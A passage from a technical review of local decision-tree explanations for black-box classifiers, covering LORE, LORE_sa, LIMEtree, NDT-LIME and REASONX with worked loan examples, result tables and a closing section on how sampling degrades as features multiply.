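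Each of the two searches yields 500 points by default, and together these points form the neighbourhood. LORE has no kernel and weights every point equally, so the tree is local only because the points lie near the instance. In a two-dimensional example with a random forest, the generated points were denser around the decision boundary than uniformly random ones. But the fitness functions also separate the two groups, gathering points with the same class close to the instance and points with the other class just beyond the boundary. If few points lie between the groups, there is little data to determine the tree's exact threshold.

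### A refused loan

In the paper's worked example, the black box refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The local tree first tests whether the applicant is older than 25, then tests the job of younger applicants and the income of older ones. The table lists the applicant's own leaf and the four leaves that predict "grant". The third column shows LORE's count, and the last shows the count the foil tree would use for the same tree.

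| Path to the leaf | Prediction | Conditions the applicant fails | Decision nodes between the leaf and the fact-leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900 | deny | 0 | – |
| age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | grant | 1 | 1 |
| age above 17 and at most 25, other job | grant | 1 | 3 |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, other job | grant | 2 | 5 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | grant | 2 | 4 |

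The first row is the factual rule: the tree predicts "deny" because the applicant is at most 25, is a clerk and has an income of at most 900. LORE then keeps the contrastive rules with the fewest failed conditions, which here means the income rule and the job rule. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both, an obvious slip for "grant".)

The program turns a contrastive rule into a counterfactual instance by changing only the features whose conditions the applicant fails, moving each to the nearest value that satisfies the rule. Under the income rule, the counterfactual is a 22-year-old clerk with an income just above 900. Under the job rule, it is a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800.

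Both rules include every condition on the path to the leaf. They are longer than the foil tree's rules, but they cannot omit a condition that matters, the way the rule for the Virginica flower did.

The foil tree would return only the income rule, because one node lies between the income leaf and the fact-leaf, while three lie between the job leaf and the fact-leaf. The two methods can also choose different leaves. For example, the tree might contain one more test, so that young clerks with an income above 900 get the loan only if they own a car, which this applicant does not. The path through income would then require two changes but have only two nodes between the leaves, while the path through the job would still require one change and have three nodes in between. The foil tree would return the rule that requires earning more and getting a car, whereas LORE would return the rule that requires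 changing jobs. The number of nodes between two leaves depends on the order in which the greedy learner made its splits, not on the applicant.

### How often the tree agreed with the black box

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets about people: Adult (48,842 records, classified by income above or below $50,000), COMPAS (the risk scores of over 10,000 defendants) and German credit (1,000 borrowers). They trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on 80% of each data set and explained the predictions for the remaining 20%. For comparison, they trained one global tree on all the test instances.

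The hit rate is the share of instances that the tree and the black box classify the same way. Fidelity is an F1 score on the points used to train the tree, not on new points nearby.

| Data set | Tree | Hit rate | Fidelity | Depth of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | local (LORE) | 0.942 | 0.992 | 4.72 |
| | global | 0.902 | 0.935 | 12.00 |
| German credit | local (LORE) | 0.925 | 0.988 | 4.95 |
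| | global | 0.880 | 0.571 | 6.00 |

A hit rate of 0.942 means that for about 6 defendants in 100, the local tree predicts a different class from the black box for the person whose score it should explain. The factual rule then gives reasons for a decision the black box did not make, and the contrastive rules lead to the class the black box already assigned. These failures cannot be detected from the fidelity of 0.992.

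The hit rates support local trees, which on COMPAS were right about 4 percentage points more often than the global tree and were much smaller. The fidelity scores are less comparable. The global tree was trained on the test instances, so on German credit its hit rate and its fidelity describe the same points. It agrees with the black box on 88% of them but has an F1 score of only 0.571, probably because it misses many members of the rarer class. LORE's neighbourhoods are meant to be evenly split between the two classes, which protects the local trees from this penalty. The global tree also had only about 200 German borrowers to learn from, while LORE generated a new neighbourhood for each borrower. A global tree trained with extra generated points, as in Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, would have been a stronger baseline.

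It is also unclear which black boxes these figures cover. The paper describes them as averages over all three, but elsewhere it gives LORE's hit rates on German credit as 0.925 for the random forest, 0.980 for the neural network and 1.00 for the support vector machine. These average 0.968, so the table's figure of 0.925 seems to be for the random forest alone, the black box on which LORE's hit rate was lowest.

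A second experiment kept the tree learner and replaced the genetic search with simpler ways of obtaining a neighbourhood. The results are averages over all data sets and black boxes:

| Neighbourhood | Hit rate | Fidelity | Hit rate on counterfactual instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic search | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest test instances | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.349 |
| nearest instances plus random points | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.494 |
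| the same, thinned by instance selection | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.501 |
| the same, balanced by duplicating points | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.491 |

The neighbourhood balanced by duplication had a slightly higher hit rate than LORE, although Guidotti and colleagues conclude that LORE beat all the alternatives. Balancing the classes seems to matter at least as much as the genetic search for classifying the instance itself. The search has a clearer advantage in the last column, which measures agreement on the counterfactual instances and so matters most for contrastive explanation.

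Even there, LORE reached only 0.588. In about four cases in ten, an applicant who made exactly the changes the tree specified would have got a different decision from the one the tree predicted. One likely reason is that a counterfactual instance lies at the edge of its leaf. If the tree's threshold is 900 and the black box's is 930, an applicant who raises their income to 901 is still refused, although the rule is correct for most incomes above 900. Agreement was better on the neighbourhood points the contrastive rules covered, with an F1 score of 0.756.

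LORE also had a higher hit rate than LIME in six of nine combinations of data set and black box. Its hit rate was lower with the neural networks for Adult (0.918 against 0.998) and German credit. To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues explained each instance ten times and compared the features in the rules, dividing the number shared by the number that appeared in either rule. With neural networks and support vector machines, LORE scored between 0.69 and 0.87, while Anchor, a rule-based method from the makers of LIME, scored between 0.32 and 0.79. LORE was more stable, but its rules still changed noticeably between runs.

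### LORE_sa: five neighbourhoods and one merged tree

*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) introduces LORE_sa to reduce these differences between runs. LORE_sa generates five neighbourhoods, trains one tree on each and merges the five trees into one. It also handles more than two classes, but the user cannot choose the foil, because the second search accepts any class other than the fact. A defendant with a high risk score may therefore get one rule for "medium" and another for "low". Guidotti and colleagues leave it to future work to steer the search towards a particular class.

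The fitness functions changed too. The program now minimises

$$d(x,z) + l(x,z) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) + \bigl(1 - l(x,z)\bigr),$$

where $l$ is the cosine distance between the class probabilities that the black box gives to $x$ and to $z$, and copies of $x$ have infinite cost. According to the paper, uniting the results of both searches guarantees a balanced neighbourhood. But the second function no longer tests whether the class has changed. Suppose the black box refuses the applicant with a probability of 0.9. A point that it would barely accept, with a probability of 0.55, has $1 - l = 0.71$, so at a distance of 0.4 its total cost is 1.11. A near-copy of the applicant at a distance of 0.01 costs only 1.01 and wins. If the boundary is far away, the search for the foil can therefore return points from the class of the fact.

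The paper's results for German credit suggest that this happened. The factual rules covered 87% of the points in the neighbourhood on average, with a precision of 1.00, meaning that the black box gave all the covered points the same class as the fact. On average, then, at least 87% of the points belonged to that class, compared with 50% in a balanced neighbourhood. The rules also had only 0.98 conditions on average, so some must have had none. A rule without conditions comes from a tree with a single leaf, which has no contrastive rules.

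The merging procedure comes from earlier work by Fan and colleagues. It overlays the trees' regions of the feature space, gives each resulting piece the class the trees jointly assign it, and removes splits whose branches all predict the same class. For example, suppose five trees each split only on income, at 870, 890, 900, 920 and 1,100, and decide by majority vote. A majority predicts "grant" exactly when the income is above 900, so the merged tree has one split, at this median threshold. The neighbourhood that produced the outlying threshold of 1,100 hardly affects the result.

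Guidotti and colleagues call the merge lossless because the merged tree gives every point the same class as the five trees together. The merge therefore adds no errors, but any error that most of the trees share remains.

If the merged tree misclassifies the instance, the program restarts, which happened in 0.4% of cases. The final tree therefore always agrees with the black box on the instance, so the factual rule never explains the wrong decision. But because the program discards every tree that fails this test, passing it is only weak evidence of how well the tree matches the black box on nearby points.

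### Fixed features and checked instances

A rule that requires applicants to be younger or of another sex is useless to them, though it may interest a judge or an auditor. LORE_sa therefore accepts constraints that a feature must stay as it is, must not increase or must not decrease. In the 2022 version of the loan example, the applicant is a 22-year-old man with an income of 800 and no car. Two rules each have only one condition that he fails; one requires an income above 900, and the other requires being female. With the constraint "sex = male", only the income rule remains.

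The paper's test requires the conditions on a path to logically imply the constraints on the features they mention. This works for sex but is too strict for age. The income rule contains "age at most 25", which does not imply "age = 22", so fixing the age at 22 would eliminate a rule that the applicant can satisfy at that age. Every path in the example contains a condition on age, so the test would eliminate every rule. A better test would check whether the applicant's current values for the fixed features satisfy the path's conditions on those features. The software presumably does something like this, because the experiments with a fixed age still produced rules.

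The program applies the constraints only after it has trained the tree, so the genetic search still varies the fixed features and the tree may split on them. On the Adult data, Guidotti and colleagues fixed age, race, sex, native country and marital status. The average number of contrastive rules fell from 2.9 to 1.8, and the number of changes each required rose from 1.3 to 2.2.

The result also depends on the user's list of constraints being complete. In a COMPAS example, the constraints fixed a defendant's age, race and sex. The remaining rules called for fewer prior arrests or more days between screening and arrest, neither of which the defendant can change.

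Finally, LORE_sa queries the black box about each counterfactual instance and withholds the instance if the class has not changed. This check addresses the weakest result of the 2018 paper. However, LORE_sa does not withhold the rule behind a failed instance, so the user may still see it. Guidotti and colleagues do not report how often instances fail this check.

### Stability, fidelity and correct features

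The 2022 experiments used ten tabular data sets with 4 to 23 features and four kinds of black box. To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues turned each explanation into a row of ones and zeros showing which features it mentions. For "instability nearby", they compared an instance with its five nearest neighbours in the data and took the largest ratio of the distance between their explanations to the distance between the instances. "Instability on repetition" is the largest distance between explanations across five runs on the same instance. Lower is better for both. The pooled variant in the table omits the merge and trains one tree on all five neighbourhoods, with labels from the five trees. SHAP uses game theory to assign each feature a share of the prediction.

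| Method | Fidelity | Features or conditions in the explanation | Instability nearby | Instability on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.996 | 4.9 | 0.123 | 0.259 |
| LORE_sa | 0.992 | 4.0 | 0.073 | 0.107 |
| LORE_sa, pooled variant | 0.999 | 5.1 | 0.083 | 0.107 |
| Anchor | 0.912 | 5.0 | 0.174 | 0.651 |
| LIME | 0.904 | 9.7 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| SHAP | not applicable | 6.1 | 0.608 | 0.017 |

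LORE_sa and the pooled variant both more than halved LORE's instability across repeated runs, which suggests that the improvement comes from using five neighbourhoods rather than from merging trees. Merging did shorten the rules and slightly reduce the instability between neighbouring instances. SHAP was the most stable across repeated runs, which Guidotti and colleagues attribute to its comparing every instance with a single typical record in this experiment.

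These measures don't take thresholds into account. If the rule from one run requires an applicant to earn more than 900 and the rule from the next requires more than 1,400, the two explanations count as identical because both use income.

The reported precision is harder to interpret. LORE_sa's factual rules covered 74% of the neighbourhood on average with a precision of 0.772, compared with 49% and 0.993 for LORE. Guidotti and colleagues say LORE_sa gives up some precision for more general rules. But rules with these averages would be wrong on roughly 17% of the points in the neighbourhood, while a tree with a fidelity of 0.992 is wrong on less than 1%. Each rule is a path in the tree, so the precision and fidelity figures can hardly describe the same trees and points. In the appendix, LORE_sa's precision with the standard settings is between 0.96 and 1.00, which fits the fidelity much better.

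The appendix also compares the genetic search with purely random neighbourhoods. For random forests, the search raised fidelity from 0.76 to 0.97 but reduced instability only from 0.79 to 0.76. The fidelity gain is hard to judge because each tree was evaluated only on points from its own sampler. The genetic search produces two groups that lie further apart, which makes them easier for any tree to separate.

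A test with known answers avoids this problem. Guidotti and colleagues generated 1,400 artificial data sets with between 2 and 128 features, some of which were pure noise. The black box was a rule-based classifier for half of the data sets and a linear model for the other half. They used an F1 score to compare the features in each explanation with those the black box used for that instance. For example, if an explanation includes age and income but the true features are income and job, it scores 0.5.

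With up to 16 features, LORE_sa scored higher than all its competitors. With more features, it only matched LIME and SHAP on the rule-based black boxes and scored slightly below them on the linear ones. It lost its advantage even though the rule-based black boxes came from decision trees and so should have suited a method that trains a tree. Like the stability scores, this test checks only whether an explanation names the right features, so a rule with a badly wrong threshold can get a perfect score.

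Later results are less favourable on stability. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) compares rule-based methods on gradient-boosted trees, a black box that adds up the outputs of many small trees. LORE's robustness scores on six data sets ranged from 0.038 to 0.215, where higher is better, and were lower than those of all four other tree-based methods on every data set. Its faithfulness ranged from 0.503 to 0.762, within the range of those four methods on three data sets and below it on the other three. The table lists the method only as LORE, so the results may not apply to LORE_sa.

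### Queries and running time

The genetic search needs the black box's output for every row in every generation. LORE runs two searches of 500 rows for ten generations, or about 10,000 queries per explanation. LORE_sa runs ten searches of 500 rows for 20 generations, or about 100,000 queries unless the program stores and reuses earlier outputs. This many queries is acceptable for a model that runs locally but may be impossible for one accessed through a paid or rate-limited service. Both papers assume that the user can query the black box as often as necessary.

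For a support vector machine, LORE_sa took about 8 seconds per explanation on COMPAS and German credit and 62 seconds on Adult. LIME took between 0.2 and 3.1 seconds on the same data. LORE_sa averaged 316 seconds over all data sets and black boxes, so some other combinations must have taken far longer. The genetic search accounts for more than 90% of the running time, but its ten runs are independent and could be done in parallel.

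The current Python package offers a genetic sampler, a faster random sampler and a mixture of both. Its documentation for a June 2026 version, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, carries the label "Stable & Actionable" but describes training a single tree on one neighbourhood. Users would need to check which procedure the package runs before relying on the 2022 stability figures. The sample output also shortens a contrastive rule to "IF income > 50000 THEN prediction = 'approved'", omitting the other conditions on the path.

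## Other local trees: several classes at once, soft splits and queries with constraints

The foil tree and LORE train on class labels, so they treat a point with a predicted refusal probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. A regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers instead of classes, can approximate the probabilities themselves, and one tree can do this for several classes at once. Sokol and Flach proposed such a surrogate in *LIMEtree* (2020), which later appeared in a journal as *LIMETREE* (2025).

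### One tree for several classes

Most explanation methods deal with one class at a time. A user who wants to compare classes has to combine several explanations, and Sokol and Flach warn in *LIMEtree* that these can contradict each other. Suppose a bank's black box can grant a loan, refuse it or refer it to an employee, and an analyst fits a separate regression tree to the probability of each outcome. The "grant" tree splits income at 27 and assigns a probability of 0.6 to everyone above that. The "refuse" tree splits at 30 and assigns 0.7 to everyone up to 30. The trees then give an applicant with an income of 28 a 60% chance of a grant and a 70% chance of a refusal. This applicant already meets the condition for "grant", so the trees can't usefully explain why the bank refused the loan.

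Each tree may still be the best available fit to its own class. The trees conflict because each one averages the black box's output over a different region.

LIMEtree takes the same input as LIME, a weighted sample around the instance with the black box's probabilities, but fits one tree to all the classes in a set $C$. With $f_c$ and $g_c$ for the probabilities that the black box and the tree give to class $c$, the tree minimises

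$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \sum_{c \in C} \bigl(f_c(z) - g_c(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Each split has to reduce the error summed over all the classes, and each leaf stores one average probability per class. If $C$ contains every class, the black box's probabilities add up to 1 at each point, so their averages in a leaf also add up to 1. The applicant with an income of 28 falls into one leaf and gets probabilities that are consistent with each other, though they may be wrong.

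The Iris flowers show what comes out. Suppose the black box again classifies all 150 correctly, this time with full certainty. Splitting petal width at 0.8 and then at 1.75 gives three leaves:

| Petal width | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| above 0.8 and at most 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| above 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

This tree covers all six questions of the form "why this species and not that one", whereas the foil tree method would train a new tree for each of the three possible foils. The thresholds also stay the same when the user swaps fact and foil.

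Sharing a tree has a drawback when there are many classes and the tree must stay small, because the learner puts its few splits where they reduce the total error most, which may be far from the boundary the user asked about. A foil tree uses all its splits for the foil.

*LIMEtree* also guarantees perfect fidelity if the simplified representation $z'$ is bijective, meaning that each simplified point corresponds to exactly one black-box input and vice versa. An image divided into ten segments can meet this condition if the program either shows each segment or covers it with a fixed colour. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible images, and a tree that gives each its own leaf reproduces the black box exactly on all of them.

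Tabular data often break the condition. Suppose the simplified feature is "income in the same band as the applicant's" and the band runs from 20 to 30. Incomes of 21 and 29 then have the same feature value. If the black box gives them different outputs, no tree built on this feature can match both.

Even where the guarantee holds, the tree it requires may be too large to read. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations, and a tree small enough to serve as an explanation will usually have to merge some that have different outputs. A short contrastive rule can therefore be wrong even though a large enough tree could copy the black box on the simplified points.

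Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on image and tabular classification, using quantitative experiments and a pilot user study, and report advantages in a wide range of settings. But LIMEtree both replaces LIME's linear models with a tree and shares one surrogate across classes instead of fitting one for each. Measuring how much the sharing contributes would require a comparison with separate trees for each class.

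### A tree with soft splits

An ordinary tree's prediction jumps at each threshold, while the black box's probability may rise gradually. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to remove this mismatch with NDT-LIME. The method again starts with a weighted, labelled sample and trains an ordinary local tree on it. It then turns the tree into a small neural network and tunes the network.

The conversion gives the network one unit for each split and one for each leaf. For example, the loan tree grants a loan if income is above 30 and debts are at most 10. Its income unit outputs +1 above 30 and −1 otherwise, and its debt unit outputs +1 above 10 and −1 otherwise. The unit for the "grant" leaf adds the income output, subtracts the debt output and then subtracts 1. An applicant with an income of 35 and debts of 5 scores $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which switches the leaf on. With an income of 25 and the same debts,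 the score is $-1 + 1 - 1 = -1$, and the leaf stays off. The last layer returns the value stored in the leaf that is on, so at this stage the network gives the same predictions as the tree.

The amount to subtract for a leaf behind $l$ splits is $l - 1$. The paper prints half of that, which would activate a leaf three splits deep even if the case failed one of the three conditions. This may just be a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method from the formulas should correct it.

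The program then replaces each jump from −1 to +1 with a smooth curve, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. Because the network is now smooth, the program can use gradient descent to adjust all the splits and leaf values together and reduce the weighted squared error, whereas a greedy learner fixes one split at a time. The output is a rule or a list of feature weights.

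Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared this surrogate with a linear model and an ordinary tree on eight data sets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. They measured fidelity by R-squared, the share of the variance in the black box's output that a surrogate reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

| Data set | Linear model | Tree | Soft tree |
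|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree was more faithful than the linear model on six data sets but clearly less faithful on Diabetes and Ames Housing. The soft tree scored higher than the ordinary tree on every data set, but still well below the linear model on Ames Housing. On Diabetes, it scored only 0.034 higher than the linear model, a difference about as large as the reported spread of the soft tree's score.

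A tree does badly when many features each have a small, steady effect. Suppose the output is a sum of ten independent features, each spread evenly over its range and contributing equally. A linear model fits this sum perfectly. Splitting one feature at its midpoint removes three quarters of that feature's variance, or 7.5% of the total. A tree with three levels of splits can therefore reach an R-squared of at most 0.225, and it would need ten levels and 1,024 leaves to reach 0.75.

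The two data sets on which the line did better seem to be regression problems, where the black box predicts a number and there is no fact or foil. One covers house prices, and the other, "Diabetes", is probably the common benchmark on disease progression, not the Pima data used to test the foil tree. The tree did better than the line on all five classification data sets. Those results are more relevant to contrastive explanation, although even the soft tree left almost half of the variance on Wine unexplained. If the surrogates were also trained on the points used for scoring, the comparison favours the more flexible ones.

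For a contrastive explanation, the soft tree must also remain readable as rules. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that it does, because the smoothing does not obscure the path from the top of the tree to a leaf. That seems right only when the splits are steep. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 1, so on a feature scaled from 0 to 1, a case 0.05 above the threshold gives an output of 0.05 instead of 1, and a case 0.05 below gives −0.05 instead of −1. The network barely separates the two cases, and several leaves contribute to each prediction. Tuning can make a split steeper by increasing its weight, but the loss has no term that favours steep splits.

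Their own illustration, which uses two features from the Wine data, supports this. When they softened the splits without tuning the network, its decision regions became irregular and no longer resembled the tree's. Tuning restored a sensible boundary, but it was smooth and did not follow the tree's straight edges. A threshold read from such a network may therefore not be the value at which the predicted class changes.

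The published scores do not show whether the rules are faithful, because R-squared measures the network's numerical output and the stability scores compare lists of feature weights. A direct test would turn the tuned splits back into hard ones and measure the fidelity of the resulting tree. If it were close to that of the soft tree, the rules would be safe to use. Otherwise, the gain in fidelity would apply only to the soft tree, which the user never sees.

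### Searching a tree under constraints

REASONX, by State and colleagues, changes how an analyst obtains a contrastive rule from a tree without changing the tree itself. It takes a finished tree, an instance and any conditions the user wants to impose. The tree can be the classifier itself or a global or local surrogate.

Every path is a list of inequalities, so each leaf is a region with flat sides. For each leaf that predicts the foil, the program looks for the point $z$ in that region that is closest to the instance $x$. With features scaled so that each has a range of 1, the default distance is the sum of the changes. The program can minimise it with linear constraints by introducing a helper variable $t_i$ for each numerical feature:

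$$\min_{z,\,t} \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i - x_i \le t_i, \quad x_i - z_i \le t_i, \quad z \in \text{leaf}, \quad z \in U,$$

where $U$ contains the user's conditions. A change to a categorical feature counts as 1. Because categories need whole-number variables, this is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem with established solvers.

In the loan tree, an applicant with an income of 25 and debts of 5 needs an income above 30. There is no smallest number above 30, so the program requires a small margin above the threshold, 0.01 in the experiments. The answer is an income of 30.01 and debts of 5.

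Conditions can also link features. Suppose the applicant can raise their income only by taking a course on credit, and each extra unit of income adds half a unit of debt. The nearest solution now has an income of 30.01 and debts of about 7.5. With starting debts of 8, the applicant would end above 10.5, and the program would report that no solution exists. LORE_sa's constraints can hold a feature fixed or limit the direction of change, but they cannot express such a link.

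REASONX also avoids LORE_sa's overly strict test for fixed features by checking only whether at least one solution satisfies both the path and the user's conditions.

The program solves the problem separately for each foil-leaf and returns all the solutions with their distances. In an example with two features, one leaf gave a solution at a distance of 0.18 and another at 0.89. The user can choose the closest solution or a more distant one that is easier to achieve. The program measures distance in the feature space, whereas the foil tree counts nodes, but it still treats a full-range change in income as equal to a full-range change in debts.

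With the alternative distance, which counts only the largest change, the answer can be a whole region. Suppose incomes range over 100 units and debts over 50, and the applicant's income must rise by 5% of its range. Their debts can then change by up to 2.5 units in either direction, also 5% of their range, without increasing the distance. On one data set with ten features, such regions had up to nine dimensions, while the default distance always gave a single point.

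A query can also involve several trees. State and colleagues trained two trees on different halves of the Adult data to imitate a model that an operator retrains over time. For one person, the first tree predicted a high income if their capital gain was above 5,095.5 and at most 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5. In the second tree, these ranges began at 5,119.0 and 7,073.5. Both trees therefore predict the foil, a high income, if the gain is above 5,119.0 and at most 5,316.5, or above 7,073.5. An analyst could run the same query on local trees from repeated samples to find a change they all agree on.

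This optimisation does not correct errors in the surrogate. Like LORE's counterfactual instances, the nearest point lies at the edge of a leaf, so the black box can easily assign it to a class other than the foil. REASONX therefore includes a check against the black box. If the answer is a single point, the program queries the black box once at that point. If it is a region, the program draws 10,000 points uniformly from it and reports the share that the black box assigns to the foil. The check requires limits on the numerical features and fixed values for the others. Uniform sampling also ignores correlations between features, so the share may differ among realistic cases.

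State and colleagues compared REASONX, using a global tree on the Adult data, with DiCE, a program that searches directly for counterfactual instances. REASONX's closest answers were at an average distance of 0.065 from the instance, against 0.82 or more for DiCE. But REASONX gave an answer for only 96% of instances, while DiCE always found one. The comparison also leaves out how many of REASONX's answers the black box confirmed, and a short distance matters little if the class does not change.

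### Faithful trees without a contrast

State and colleagues also tested REASONX with local surrogates, on five data sets from credit and income prediction. For each of 100 instances per data set, they generated 10,000 points, labelled them with a gradient-boosted tree model and trained a tree with at most three levels of splits. They held back 30% of the points from training to measure fidelity. For comparison, the last two columns give the results for a single global tree.

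| Data set | Features the sampler varied | Local fidelity | Local tree gave a contrastive rule | Global fidelity | Global tree gave a contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 of 8 | 0.946 | 100% | 0.921 | 93% |
| South German Credit | 3 of 20 | 0.952 | 65% | 0.767 | 77% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 of 10 | 0.874 | 100% | 0.983 | 99% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 8 of 11 | 0.994 | 96% | 0.921 | 92% |
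| Australian Credit Approval | 6 of 14 | 0.991 | 80% | 0.905 | 90% |

On South German Credit, the local trees agreed with the black box on 95.2% of the held-out points but produced no contrastive rule for 35 of the 100 instances. On Australian Credit, they agreed on 99.1% and produced no rule for 20 instances. The global trees agreed with the black box less often on both data sets but produced a rule more often. The local trees' agreement was lowest on Give Me Some Credit, at 87.4%, yet they produced a contrastive rule for every instance.

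State and colleagues attribute the missing rules to neighbourhoods too narrow to cross the decision boundary. If the black box refuses every generated applicant, a single-leaf tree that always predicts "refuse" has a fidelity of 1.00 and no foil-leaf. If the black box grants a loan to only 1% of the generated applicants and no leaf collects enough of them to predict "grant", the tree has a fidelity of 0.99 but still has no foil-leaf from which to answer the question.

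Such cases also raise the average fidelity. If all 35 failures on South German Credit were trees with a fidelity of 1.00, the 65 trees that did provide a contrast would have averaged about 0.93, which is below the headline figure.

The sampler drew points uniformly, letting each continuous feature vary by up to one standard deviation from the instance's value and keeping all categorical and ordinal features fixed. On South German Credit, this fixed 17 of the 20 features. The sampled points therefore could not show whether changing one of those 17 would have led the black box to grant the loan, even if the other three had varied more widely.

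The two data sets on which the sampler varied the smallest share of features also had the fewest contrastive rules. Five data sets are too few to separate the effect of fixed features from that of a narrow range, but fixing features clearly restricts the answers. State and colleagues acknowledge that their local explanations assume these features cannot change. That assumption is reasonable for an applicant's place of birth, but for a savings category it may hide the change the applicant could most easily make.

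The local trees gave closer contrastive instances than the global ones on most of the data sets. On South German Credit, for example, the average distance was 0.121 for the local trees and 0.655 for the global ones. Part of this difference may come from the sampler, because instances far from the boundary get no local rule, so the average leaves out their large distances.

State and colleagues treat the sampler as a preprocessing step outside REASONX and suggest replacing it with a more stable one such as LORE's, which searches for points of another class.

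## Why sampling around a point becomes unreliable as features multiply

Some of the local trees that State and colleagues trained gave no contrastive rule because the neighbourhood did not reach the decision boundary. Letting every feature vary and sampling more widely can fix this when there are only a handful of features. With dozens or hundreds, the sampled points lie far from the instance, and attempts to bring them closer either discard most of the sample or leave it short of the boundary. Such difficulties are called the "curse of dimensionality", a term Richard Bellman introduced in 1961.

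The size of the effect is easy to calculate for simple samplers. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for data in which each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and a sampler that adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to each feature of the instance.

### Distances concentrate

With $d$ features and noise values $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_d$, the squared distance between a sampled point and the instance is

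$$D^2 = \varepsilon_1^2 + \dots + \varepsilon_d^2 .$$

Each term averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so $D^2$ averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The distance itself is therefore close to $\sqrt{d}$, which grows with $d$, while its standard deviation stays at about $\sqrt{2d}/(2\sqrt{d}) = 0.71$. The last two columns give typical values for a sample of 5,000 points.

| Features | Average distance | Standard deviation | Nearest point | Farthest point |
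|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 12.6 |

With two features, some of the sampled points are almost copies of the instance, but with 100, none are close, because a close point has to be close on every feature at once. A single noise value lies within 0.5 of zero 38% of the time, but ten values all do so only about 7 times in 100,000.

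Normal noise is not a special case. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result for a fixed number of random points and a query point. If, for some constant $p > 0$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{\mathbb{E}[D^p]}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty ,$$

then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. For the normal noise above and $p = 2$, the variance is $2d/d^2 = 2/d$, so the condition holds.

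According to Beyer and colleagues, the result also holds when every feature correlates with every other, or when each new feature varies less than the last. It fails when all features are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line and the problem is really one-dimensional. In their simulations with a million points and independent, uniformly distributed features, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

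Using a different measure of distance changes the figures only slightly. In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) recommend the sum of absolute differences over the Euclidean distance for high-dimensional data, and report even better results with "fractional" distances, which use powers below 1. For normal noise on 100 features, the standard deviation of the distance is 7.1% of its average with the Euclidean distance, 7.6% with the sum of absolute differences, and about 8.5% with a fractional distance that uses a power of one half. All three percentages shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Switching to these distances may well help with clustering, but it does not put any sampled points near the instance.

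Distance concentration harms the tree learner only indirectly, through the kernel that turns distances into weights and through the region the sampled points cover, because a decision tree never computes a distance itself.

### The kernel-width dilemma

A kernel is supposed to restore locality by giving distant points little weight. The calculations here use the form

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

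where $\nu$ is the kernel width. The extra factor of 2, compared with the formula from Ribeiro and colleagues, means that a point one width away has a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37.

Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

Four points with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 1 and the other three have weights of 0.1 each, the effective sample size is $1.3^2/1.03 \approx 1.6$.

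For normal noise and a width of 1, the average weight is $2^{-d/2}$ and the average squared weight is $3^{-d/2}$. In a large sample, the effective share is therefore

$$\frac{(2^{-d/2})^2}{3^{-d/2}} = 0.75^{\,d/2}, \qquad \text{and for any width } \nu: \quad \left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\nu^2)^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

LIME's default width, $0.75\sqrt{d}$, grows with the number of features. The table compares the two choices.

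| Features | Worth of 5,000 points at width 1 | LIME's default width | Worth of 5,000 points at the default width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,750 | 1.1 | 3,890 |
| 10 | 1,190 | 2.4 | 4,460 |
| 20 | 280 | 3.4 | 4,680 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.3 | 4,850 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 7.5 | 4,920 |

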